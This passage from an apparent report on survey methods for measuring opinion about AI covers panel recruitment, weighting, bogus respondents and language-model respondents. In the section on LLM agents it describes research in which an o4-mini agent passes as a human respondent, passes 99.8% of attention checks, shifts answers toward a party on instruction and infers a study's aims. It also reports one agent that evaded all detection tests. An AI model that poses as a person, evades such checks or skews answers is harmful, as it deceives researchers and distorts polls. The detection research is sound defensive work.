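Here $p_{is}$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to scenario $s$, and $y_{is}$ is the growth they expect if that scenario happens. Two people can therefore disagree about $y_i$ because they disagree about the pace of AI progress, its economic effects, or both. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the total disagreement comes from each.

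For example, two invented economists, Ana and Ben, both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, so her overall forecast is 2.2%. Ben gives it a 60% chance and expects 6% growth, so his is 4.4%. If both used the average probability of 40% but kept their own growth figures, their forecasts would be 2.4% and 3.6%, a gap of 1.2 points. If they instead used the average growth figure of 4.5% for rapid progress but kept their own probabilities, the gap would be 1 point. So 1.2 points of their 2.2-point disagreement come from differing views on AI's effect on growth, and 1 point from differing views on its pace.

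Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different economic effects, rather than because they expected it to develop at a different pace. This contradicts the view that economists and technologists differ mostly over how AI will develop. The adversarial collaboration on extinction had a similar result.

The scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030, but some of the economic forecasts run to 2050. Two experts who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different AI systems 20 years later. The decomposition would probably count this difference as disagreement about economic effects, although it is partly about AI progress. Scenarios that also described AI in 2040 or 2050 would better separate the two kinds of disagreement.

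The same survey suggests that experts don't approve of every specific policy they are asked about. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers affected by AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three policies.

### What summaries leave out

Most people read only the summary of a survey, which tends to be more confident than the full report. *New Survey*, a blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues about their survey of AGI safety practices, announced a "Broad Expert Consensus" and opened with "overwhelming support" for many practices. The percentages justify those words, but a reader needs the full paper's warning about abstract wording to know what the experts supported.

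A dispute about LEAP shows how a summary can mislead even when its numbers are right. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published Wave 5 of the panel's survey. One question asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

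Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many forecasters who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little, for reasons explained in the full report. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement does. The organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one could eventually win by luck. A system with a 5% chance of a lucky win in each round would have a 74% chance of at least one such win in a year, if the rounds were independent.

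The complaint is largely fair. The question was about a score on one test, and "bullish" presented the answers as a general opinion about AI forecasting. But the same passage of the blog post did say that the significance of the achievement "is debated", though it didn't give the reasons.

Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, and it ends its article by advertising them. Its summary of the evidence favors its product. It describes superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on one set of questions, where the superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI system scored 0.59 (lower is better). The AI system's score was almost 50% higher than the superforecasters', which means theirs was only about a third lower.

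## How online panels recruit the public

There is a nearly complete list of American homes, but no such list of AI experts. The list of homes has postal addresses but no email addresses, so a pollster who wants a random sample of Americans to answer questions about AI online must first contact them offline. Pollsters can instead let people volunteer, which is much cheaper but brings in a different mix of people.

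### From a postal address to a panel

AP-NORC's polls on AI use AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), most of the panel's addresses come from the US Postal Service's delivery list. Where the list covers an area poorly, NORC sends staff to record the missing homes. The panel's main sampling frame covers an estimated 97% of households.

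NORC picks addresses at random and sends each household postcards and an envelope explaining the panel, then phones if it can find a number. About 6% of households join. NORC then takes a random fifth of the households that haven't joined, sends them a better offer by FedEx, and has interviewers visit their homes. About 28% of these households join.

Suppose NORC starts with 1,000 households and 60 join straight away. It follows up one in five of the other 940, or 188 households, and about 53 of them join. Each of those 53 counts as five households, for a total of about 263. The weighted recruitment rate is (60 + 263) / 1,000, or 32%, close to the 32.9% that NORC reports for the years with follow-up.

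NORC found that the people it recruited through home visits were less interested in the news, less knowledgeable about science and more conservative than those who joined earlier. A panel without them would probably overstate how closely Americans follow AI.

Pew's American Trends Panel also recruits by post, about once a year. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain that the letter includes a payment and asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the household doesn't just choose whoever is keenest to take part.

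Both panels include people who don't use the internet. About 5% of AmeriSpeak's panellists choose to answer by phone. Pew gave tablets and data plans to people without internet at home until June 2024 (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026). Interviewers now phone some panellists instead. In Pew's February 2026 survey on AI, 189 of the 5,119 respondents answered by phone.

Leaving out offline people would have a limited effect on estimates of AI use. If 5% of adults are offline and never use AI, and 52% of the rest use it, the true figure is 49.4%, so an online-only survey would be 2.6 points too high. The bigger risk is that internet users who join panels differ from those who don't.

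### Response rates and repeated surveys

Eighty-seven percent of the panellists Pew invited to the February survey completed it. But the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel or later left, was 3%. This rate is the product of the rates at each stage. For a survey of teenagers, NORC (2025) multiplied a recruitment rate of 26.3%, a retention rate of 78% and a completion rate of 50.1% to get 10.3%.

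In 2025 NORC adopted the industry's standard response-rate formula, which leaves out retention, although it thinks the standard should change. The formula would raise the teenagers' rate to 13.2% with the same number of responses. NORC's adult surveys now typically report rates of 12% to 18%. These aren't directly comparable with Pew's 3%, which accounts for people who left the panel.

AmeriSpeak panellists receive two or three survey invitations a month. People who weren't picked for the previous survey are more likely to be selected, which spreads the work, according to AP-NORC's *EPIC 2024 Project Methods and Transparency Report* (2024). Repeated surveys can still change the people who take them. Someone who answers a dozen questions about chatbots may try one and then count as a user in the next survey. Pollsters can look for this effect by comparing new recruits with long-standing members.

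In 2025, NORC also stopped routinely inviting panel members who had ignored their last ten invitations and answered no surveys for six months. This saves money and raises completion rates, but the panel still lacks their opinions.

### How opt-in panels work

Opt-in panels find members through social media, search advertisements and websites that offer rewards. YouGov surveys people who have joined its own panel. On Prolific, a platform popular with academics, researchers advertise studies to people who have signed up. Marketplaces such as Cint combine hundreds of panels, so a researcher may not know where a respondent came from. The pollster Gary Langer, a critic of opt-in research, asked providers how they recruit. In *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) reports that one provider answered "by invitation", which included a banner ad on social media.

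Respondents usually answer screening questions before reaching a survey. Some marketplaces use a router, software that sends each person to whichever survey needs them. In Langer's example, a router sends beer drinkers to one survey and gum chewers to another, so a political survey later in the queue includes neither group. The researcher who ordered the political survey wouldn't know that these people had been left out.

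Pollsters then set quotas, such as 22.8% for men aged 18 to 44, and stop accepting people from a group when its quota is full. This makes the sample resemble the population on the traits in the quotas, but the people in each group who signed up may still differ in other ways from those who didn't.

The pay is low. One platform told Langer that it recommends at least $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey. At that rate, paying 5,119 people for 15 minutes would cost about $10,000 before the platform's fees. Pew offered $5 to $15 each, with more for groups that are harder to reach, so it paid between $26,000 and $77,000 for the February survey, on top of the cost of recruiting the panel.

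Once a panel exists, probability-based surveys can be as quick as opt-in ones. Pew's February survey took seven days, as did the opt-in survey of 1,503 Americans in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), which used a market research agency and paid people in points redeemable for gift cards. Surveying people at newly sampled addresses takes much longer. The *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2026), which SSRS conducted for Pew by paper, phone and online, ran from January 30 to June 18.

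### Checking panels against known figures

Researchers can test a panel by asking about things that official statistics measure. For *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Mercer and Lau put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 Americans each in the summer of 2021. Three samples came from probability-based panels and three from opt-in sources. Mercer and Lau compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, such as smoking, home ownership and receipt of food stamps. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

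| Group | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black adults | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| No education beyond high school | 3.6 | 6.8 |

The first row uses all 28 benchmarks, and the others use 25. Among people aged 65 and older, the opt-in samples' average error was 2.6 points, nearly as low as that of the probability-based panels.

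Of the three probability-based panels, the one with the lowest cumulative response rate was the most accurate. The panels had response rates of 1.4%, 3% and 7%, and average errors of 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. Three panels are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier formula for nonresponse bias.

The probability-based panels did badly on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election. They overestimated it by eight or nine points, while the opt-in samples were at most three points too high. People who accept a random invitation to join a panel seem to be unusually engaged in politics, and may also have firmer views than other people on how governments should regulate AI.

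Pew had some stake in the outcome, because one of the probability-based panels was its own and all six samples used its weighting method. But other research reached similar conclusions. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared samples on 50 measures and found that random samples were the most accurate, whether people answered by phone or online, and opt-in samples the least.

Election polls are an exception, as Mercer and Lau acknowledge. YouGov's Doug Rivers made the same point to Undark (2024), saying the company is "competitive with anybody who's doing election polls". That is a fair defence of its election forecasts, but it is less helpful for questions about AI, where pollsters have no past results they can use to adjust a sample.

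### People who click "yes"

Many of the errors in opt-in surveys came from answers that are very unlikely to be true. Between 6% and 9% of opt-in respondents said they had received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, compared with 0.1% of American adults. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes another test that asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said yes, as did 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic.

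Mercer and Lau think these answers probably come from people who want the reward, who say "yes" to avoid being screened out and also give a false age or ethnicity. Their survey asked for the year of birth in a menu with the most recent years at the top, so claiming to be young took the least scrolling. The pattern doesn't mean that young or Hispanic people are less honest.

Such respondents matter most when the true figure is small. If a share $b$ of the sample says yes to everything and a share $p$ of the rest sincerely says yes, the survey reports

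$$b+(1-b)p$$

In the opt-in samples, 15% of people who gave an age under 30 answered yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions. With $b$ at 15%, an opinion that 3% of young people hold would appear to have 17.6% support. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew repeated the question on its own panel and got 3%. If an opt-in poll finds a surprising number of young people in love with chatbots, that number may be inflated in the same way.

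Dishonest answers can also create false trends. A YouGov survey for the Bible Society found that monthly churchgoing in Britain had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, especially among the young. YouGov later re-analysed the data, and its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* reported fraudulent respondents in some of the demographic groups central to the finding. The Bible Society withdrew its study in March 2026. Pew Research Center notes that in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random sampling, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were churchgoing Christians fell from 8% to 6% over the same years. A growing number of false answers looks like a change in the population, whereas a constant bias would have cancelled out when the two years were compared.

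### Attention checks and their side effects

Ordinary quality checks miss many of these people, and anyone who takes surveys for money has a good reason to learn how to pass them. In the benchmark study, the company running the opt-in surveys removed 259 respondents, about 1.7%, for problems such as answering too fast or giving the same answer throughout. Yet 8% of the adults who remained said yes to at least ten of the 16 questions. Mercer and Lau also cite earlier research in which trap questions failed to identify such respondents.

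Data quality also seems to depend on where the sample comes from. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that people gave better answers on panels that recruit their own members than on marketplaces, and that this difference was several times larger than the effect of machine-written answers. Its lead author works for Prolific, which recruits its own members. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

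Removing people who fail a check can introduce bias. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey of 2,015 adults on a probability-based panel run by Ipsos, includes a nonexistent service in its list of AI services, and Ipsos drops anyone who claims to have used it. This removes careless respondents, but it may also remove people who have used an AI tool and can't remember its name.

Suppose 10% of a sample fails a check like this, and 30% of those people use AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Removing them raises the estimate from 48% to 50%. That change may be acceptable, but readers can judge it only if they know how many people failed and who they were. Until December 1, Epoch AI's documentation said that nobody had selected the invented service, because Ipsos had removed those people before delivering the data.

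In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend a stricter method of running a first study and inviting only the "high quality" respondents to the main one. This should work well for experiments, but it selects unusually careful people, which is a problem when a percentage is meant to describe the public.

### What weighting can't fix

Pew first weights each panellist by their chance of being recruited, so someone with half the usual chance counts twice as much. It then adjusts the weights until the sample matches official figures on traits such as age, education and ethnicity. It also matches the sample on volunteering, voter registration and how often people use the internet, using its reference survey for the internet figures. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights so that no respondent counts for too much.

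The adjustment assumes that panel members resemble other people of the same age and education. This assumption could easily be wrong for AI use, because people who enjoy online surveys may also enjoy new online tools. In this invented example, the rate of AI use in each age and education group is ten percentage points higher among panel members than among everyone else.

| Group | Share of population | Share of panel | True AI use | AI use in panel |
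|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 20% | 35% | 70% | 80% |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| 50 and over, degree | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 and over, no degree | 30% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

The true figure for the whole population is 43%, but the unweighted panel gives 60%. Weighting counts each older person without a degree twice (30/15) and each younger graduate a little over half (20/35). That brings the estimate down to 53%, still ten points too high. In general, the error left after weighting is

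$$\sum_g W_g\,(a_g-t_g)$$

where $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $a_g$ is AI use among its panel members and $t_g$ is its true AI use. Weighting corrects the size of each group and does nothing about the difference inside the brackets.

Adding a trait linked to AI use within these groups, such as how often people go online, to the weighting would remove some of the remaining error. A pollster could also weight an opt-in sample to match AI use in a good random survey. The sample could then no longer measure AI use, but its results on attitudes to AI should improve.

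Weighting can make a poll much less precise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC's September 2026 poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of ±2.9 points, the same margin as a simple random sample of about 1,140 people. Part of the loss probably comes from AmeriSpeak's follow-up recruits, whose initial weights are about five times as large as other members'. NORC accepts less precise estimates in order to include people who would otherwise be missing.

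### Whether online panels overstate AI use

In the most direct test, conducted in Germany in 2023, the research institute GESIS recruited 1,768 people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and another 800 from a survey with a random sample. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) reports that regular ChatGPT use was twice as common in the group recruited through advertisements. The two groups' percentages differed by an average of 37% in relative terms across all the answers about use, but by only 15% across four statements about AI.

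The smaller difference in attitudes makes sense because users and non-users often agree. Suppose 40% of users and 60% of non-users think AI is developing too fast. In the invented panel above, overstating use by ten points would lower the overall figure by only two points, from 51% to 49%.

Other evidence also suggests that some opt-in samples are more familiar with AI than the public is. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study of Americans on Prolific, concluded that this was probably true of its participants. It attributes the difference partly to the platform and partly to the study's title, which told people it was about generative AI. EMI Research Solutions' *Everyone's using generative AI, right?* found that ChatGPT use ranged from 26% to 55% across the panels it compared. EMI has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells samples that blend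 several panels, but a spread that large is hard to dismiss.

American national surveys don't show such a clear pattern. The figures below for chatbots and for AI platforms come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026). The household figure is from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), and the other three are from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

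| What the survey counted | Date | Type of survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI chatbots | Feb 2026 | Probability-based panel | About half |
| Adults who used a major AI platform in the past week | Feb 2026 | Probability-based panel | 52% |
| People who use generative AI outside work | Nov 2025 | Opt-in panel | 50% |
| Adults in a household where someone used AI in the past two months | June 2025 | Census Bureau household survey | 57% |
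| Workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | Opt-in panel | 41% |
| Firms that use AI | Dec 2025 | Census Bureau business survey | 18% |

The opt-in figure for use outside work is no higher than those from the probability-based panels. It comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which draws on a pool of about 15 million people. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that the survey targets invitations by traits such as age, education and income, and drops anyone who finishes in less than half the usual time. These steps may have helped, but the surveys' questions differ and use outside work had grown by ten points in a year, so the comparison could easily hide an overstatement of a few points.

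Even the results from the two probability-based panels are hard to reconcile. SSRS's figure for weekly use is at least as high as Pew's figure for all chatbot use, which should also include less frequent users. SSRS interviews only about 1,000 people at a time, so chance could explain a few percentage points. Some people may also use an "AI platform" without thinking of it as a chatbot.

Official figures differ mainly because they measure other things. USAFacts reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had, so both members of a couple count as users even if only one of them uses AI.

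The gap between 18% of firms and 41% of workers using AI has a similar cause. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and they provide 27% of jobs. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56% of jobs and are the most likely to use AI. Allen also suggests that firms may take the Census Bureau's question to mean substantial use, while workers may count an occasional query. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services".

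### Comparing countries

Online samples are riskier for comparisons between countries because internet access varies so much. Suppose 60% of internet users in each of two countries use AI and nobody else does. If 95% of people are online in the first country and 50% in the second, true use is 57% and 30%, but an online survey would show 60% in both. If the second country's sample also comes mostly from cities, that country could even appear to be ahead.

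*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public sector workers in several countries through Prolific and found that 74% had used some form of AI in their job. In South Africa, 67% of respondents used perceptive AI, one of the study's three types of AI. According to the study, its samples don't represent each country's public sector and may leave out people with little internet access. Across the survey, 93% of respondents in technology and digital services used AI, compared with 53% in social welfare and housing, so a country whose sample contains more technology staff would look more advanced even if its government weren't.

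### When an opt-in sample is good enough

Opt-in samples are weakest at estimating how common something is, especially if it is rare or the group is small. An estimate that 8% of young Hispanic adults rely on AI for medical advice, for example, would be subject to nearly every problem the benchmark study found. A rough figure for a common opinion among all adults is safer, though an error of about six points can still make a minority look like a majority.

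Wording experiments are much less vulnerable to a panel having too many AI users, because both versions of the question go to the same mix of people. If a new wording raises support for a policy by ten points among users and non-users alike, the measured effect will be ten points whatever the share of users. The result is fairly robust even when the groups react differently. Suppose the wording adds 15 points among users and five among non-users. The average effect would be 9.3 points in the invented population, where 43% use AI, and 10.3 points in the panel, where 53% do. The panel would overstate the effect by one point, compared with ten points for AI use.

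Careless respondents usually shrink wording effects, since people who don't read a question can't react to its wording. But a 2026 study by Pape and Price, quoted by Langer, found that wording effects were larger in opt-in panels than in probability-based ones. An opt-in experiment may therefore reliably show that a wording matters but get the size of its effect wrong.

Experiments that teach people about AI need more care, because an explanation of how chatbots work may change the opinions of people who have never used one but tell regular users nothing new. According to Pew Research Center, roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and older say they never use chatbots, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50. A sample with few older non-users could miss most of the effect, and giving those few more weight would make the estimate very noisy.

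## Language models as respondents and interviewers

A language model can now complete an online questionnaire by itself, and some paid respondents ask one for help with their answers. Researchers also use models openly, to simulate respondents or to interview real people and sort what they say.

### An agent that passes as a respondent

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys without human help. In each run, the program got a random profile with traits such as age, income and party, and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would fit. The rent it reported rose with its assigned income, for example. Westwood gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

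The program could also push a result in a chosen direction. When Westwood told it to favour the Republican Party, it picked the Republican candidate for president in 97% of runs, compared with 38% without the instruction. Westwood also calculated how many false answers would have changed the results of seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 campaign. Between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

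These numbers are small because the polls were close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 false answers for the other side would reverse it. Ordinary sampling error could easily do the same. If 64% of 1,600 respondents think AI is developing too fast, hiding that majority would take about 450 false answers. But as Westwood points out, pollsters ask about most issues much less often than about elections, so a single distorted poll can attract more attention.

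Wording experiments hold up fairly well in opt-in panels but may be less reliable when language models answer the questions. When Westwood repeated a known experiment on support for military strikes, the program identified the study's purpose in 85% of runs with one version and 96% with the other. A program that adjusts its answers to fit the result the researcher seems to want could create an effect that real people don't show.

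### How common machine-written answers are

Westwood's experiment shows what is possible but doesn't measure what happens on real panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who ask a chatbot for help, people who give an agent a link to one survey, and agents that run their own panel accounts. They argue that Westwood tested only whether an agent can complete a survey, whereas the better panels also check identities and devices and follow members' behaviour across surveys. That is a good point, though one of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. This does stop others from checking the results, but publishing such a program would have been worse.

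Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents but hardly any people, and used them on seven platforms.

| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
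| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of the people who failed were real. If the tests catch a share $s$ of machine answers and wrongly flag a share $h$ of people, and $f$ is the share flagged on a platform, the share of machine answers is

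$$a=\frac{f-h}{s-h}$$

If $h$ is 2.4% and $s$ is 100%, the rate for ordinary commercial agents, this gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. Prolific's figure is based on 12 people and isn't clearly different from the in-person one. The others may be too high, because people at home can fail a test by looking up an answer or pasting text.

Prolific's own comparison of data quality across providers found far fewer. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged answers were worse than a chatbot's, so they probably came from older, simpler bots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool. The two studies found different rates, but MTurk was by far the worst in both. MTurk stopped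 accepting new customers in July 2026.

People who merely ask a chatbot for help are harder to count. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 surveys and other tasks the workers had submitted. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of these submissions, and the share did not increase over three years. Because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, even this low rate meant that 68% of workers had used ChatGPT for at least one. The use was concentrated, with 21 workers accounting for 64% of the assisted submissions.

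This also helps to explain some much higher figures. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI for open-ended questions. That figure is a share of people, and it covers only open-ended questions, where a chatbot saves the most effort. However, about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't screen.

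Asking people whether they have used AI on a study seems to give too low a figure. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had. The others took a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true but not which ones. Some lists included an extra statement about using AI on a study, and the average count for those lists was 0.14 higher, which implies that 14% had done so. But 63% of the workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the donated histories, the true share would be at least 43%. The people who donated their histories may have been unusually active, and most of them also used other AI services.

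Cheating carries little risk. Workers were paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke a clear ban on AI and had a payment decision. AI use can be detected, though. In a test by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, reported in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of 240 AI runs. One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study, built with full knowledge of their tests, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run per survey and the survey paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. Somebody who wanted to change a poll's result might not mind the loss, but would still need accounts that the panel accepted and invited.

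Probability-based panels have a simpler defence against bots, since nobody can volunteer for them. Pew Research Center estimates that someone running five bots could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with about $22 from Pew's own panel. Panel members could still ask a chatbot for help, but they have little reason to do so on a large scale.

If machines write a share $a$ of the answers to a question, they can shift the reported percentage by at most $a$. At 1%, the error is at most one percentage point, which is tolerable for a common opinion. At 40%, the survey is useless. In surveys about AI, the bias is likely to be toward approval, because people who let AI answer for them probably approve of it. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those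 who passed. The MTurk average was well above the in-person average until the team removed the suspect answers.

Before treating an opt-in survey as a survey of people, readers need to know how many respondents failed tests that people pass under supervision, and whether the main results change when those respondents are excluded. More than one test is necessary. Atske (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but no single method does so reliably.

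### Asking a model to answer as a person

Researchers who simulate survey respondents with a language model usually call the method "silicon sampling". They write a short profile, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree and a low income, and ask the model to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this for hundreds of profiles that together match the population, then count the answers as if people had given them. A more detailed version, the "digital twin", gives the model rich information about one real individual, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains.

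Using language models to simulate survey respondents became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 profiles of real respondents to American election surveys. According to the overview *AI-generated survey data*, the correlations between simulated and real vote choices were between 0.90 and 0.94, though the method failed for independents. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT with different profiles and found that about half of the statistical relationships in its answers differed from those in the human data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work showing that models' answers also change with the order and labels of the options. Simulated respondents also varied too little, a problem that a study described in *Synthetic social data* (2025) called "machine bias". Their answers cluster around a few patterns,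 and the direction of the error changes from topic to topic.

Newer models haven't solved these problems. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew study of digital twins, concluded that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In earlier tests by the polling company Verasight (*Synthetic Sampling Report IV*), overall results on familiar political questions were within four points of the truth, but the average error for subgroups was ten points and the largest was 30. The total can look accurate because subgroup errors can cancel out, as when a model puts Democrats ten points too high and Republicans ten points too low.

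Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, checked whether simulated people combine opinions the way real people do. Suppose half of a population uses AI, half wants stricter rules for it, and 35% do both. A simulated sample could match both 50% figures while only 10% do both. In that sample, 20% of AI users would want stricter rules, when the true figure is 70%.

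They took 100 questions from each of two American surveys and measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the closest simulated set. Their score is

$$\text{coverage gap}=\frac{d_{\text{real to simulated}}}{d_{\text{real to real}}}$$

where each $d$ is the distance within which 95% of real people have a match. A second sample of real people would score about 1. On the survey of social values, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A method that drew every answer at random from the real answers to that question, ignoring everything else about the person, scored 1.16. A statistical model that also kept the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both of these had access to the real data, so this isn't a fair contest, but it is striking that people assembled at random looked more realistic. Larger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, though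 no version beat the 1.04 method.

Other results are more favourable. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, found that simulated answers came close to a random-sample survey in Chile overall, with large differences between questions. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models some of a Taiwanese respondent's answers and asked them to predict others. They were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a statistical model trained on data from the same population. The statistical model's predictions also varied too little, so that fault isn't unique to language models. But the language models' accuracy ranged from 67% on party politics to 23% on Taiwan's sovereignty, and a researcher with no human data couldn't tell which questions they had predicted well.

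### Simulated opinion about AI

Opinions about AI are probably among the harder ones to simulate. A model learns about public opinion from text written before its training ended, but views on AI can change within months. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval and voting intention, which pollsters ask about often. On newer or less familiar questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. More data and bigger models didn't help. They wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this finding, but the result is consistent with Ku's.

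A model may also lean towards the views its developer trained it to express. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a "harmlessness bias", a shift towards socially desirable answers on sensitive subjects. AI companies train their models in how to discuss AI's risks, and some of that training may affect a model's answers when it plays a worried nurse or an enthusiastic engineer. Most of this research used questions about politics and social values, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be on questions about AI. Comparing models from several companies would reveal some of the bias, but not any that all the models share.

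Running more simulations doesn't fix any of this, because it reduces only sampling error.

To replace a poll about AI, a simulation would have to predict the results of new polls of random samples before anyone had seen them. It would need to get subgroups, combinations of opinions and changes over time right, as well as the overall percentages. In one such test, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points on the winning margin in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. That is not terrible, but simulations have more polls to learn from on elections than on any other subject. Pew won't use the method for its published results. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys".

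### Simulated Delphi panels

Simulated experts have done better than simulated voters, although on a different task. Lorenz and Fritz gave each panel five invented experts, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst. The panels first estimated how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks with known success rates. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points with the two leading models tested, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other agents.

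They then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, about how much AI would help people develop malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of the first human panel, and Claude Opus 4.1's was within 12.8. The match was worse for distant or open-ended questions, which include most forecasts about AI risk. Both models predicted about 65 mm of sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm.

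Agreement within a simulated panel means very little. In one of the studies, different experts simulated by the same model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round, and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of one another's answers. The same expert simulated by different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel like this would pass almost any consensus threshold because its five experts are in effect a single respondent.

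A simulated panel can still be useful for testing a questionnaire. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel misread a question about ransom payments and multiplied the payment by the chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasons, reworded the question and got answers much closer to the human ones. A similar test might have shown Saeri and colleagues the gap between their two levels of financial loss before 272 experts saw the questionnaire.

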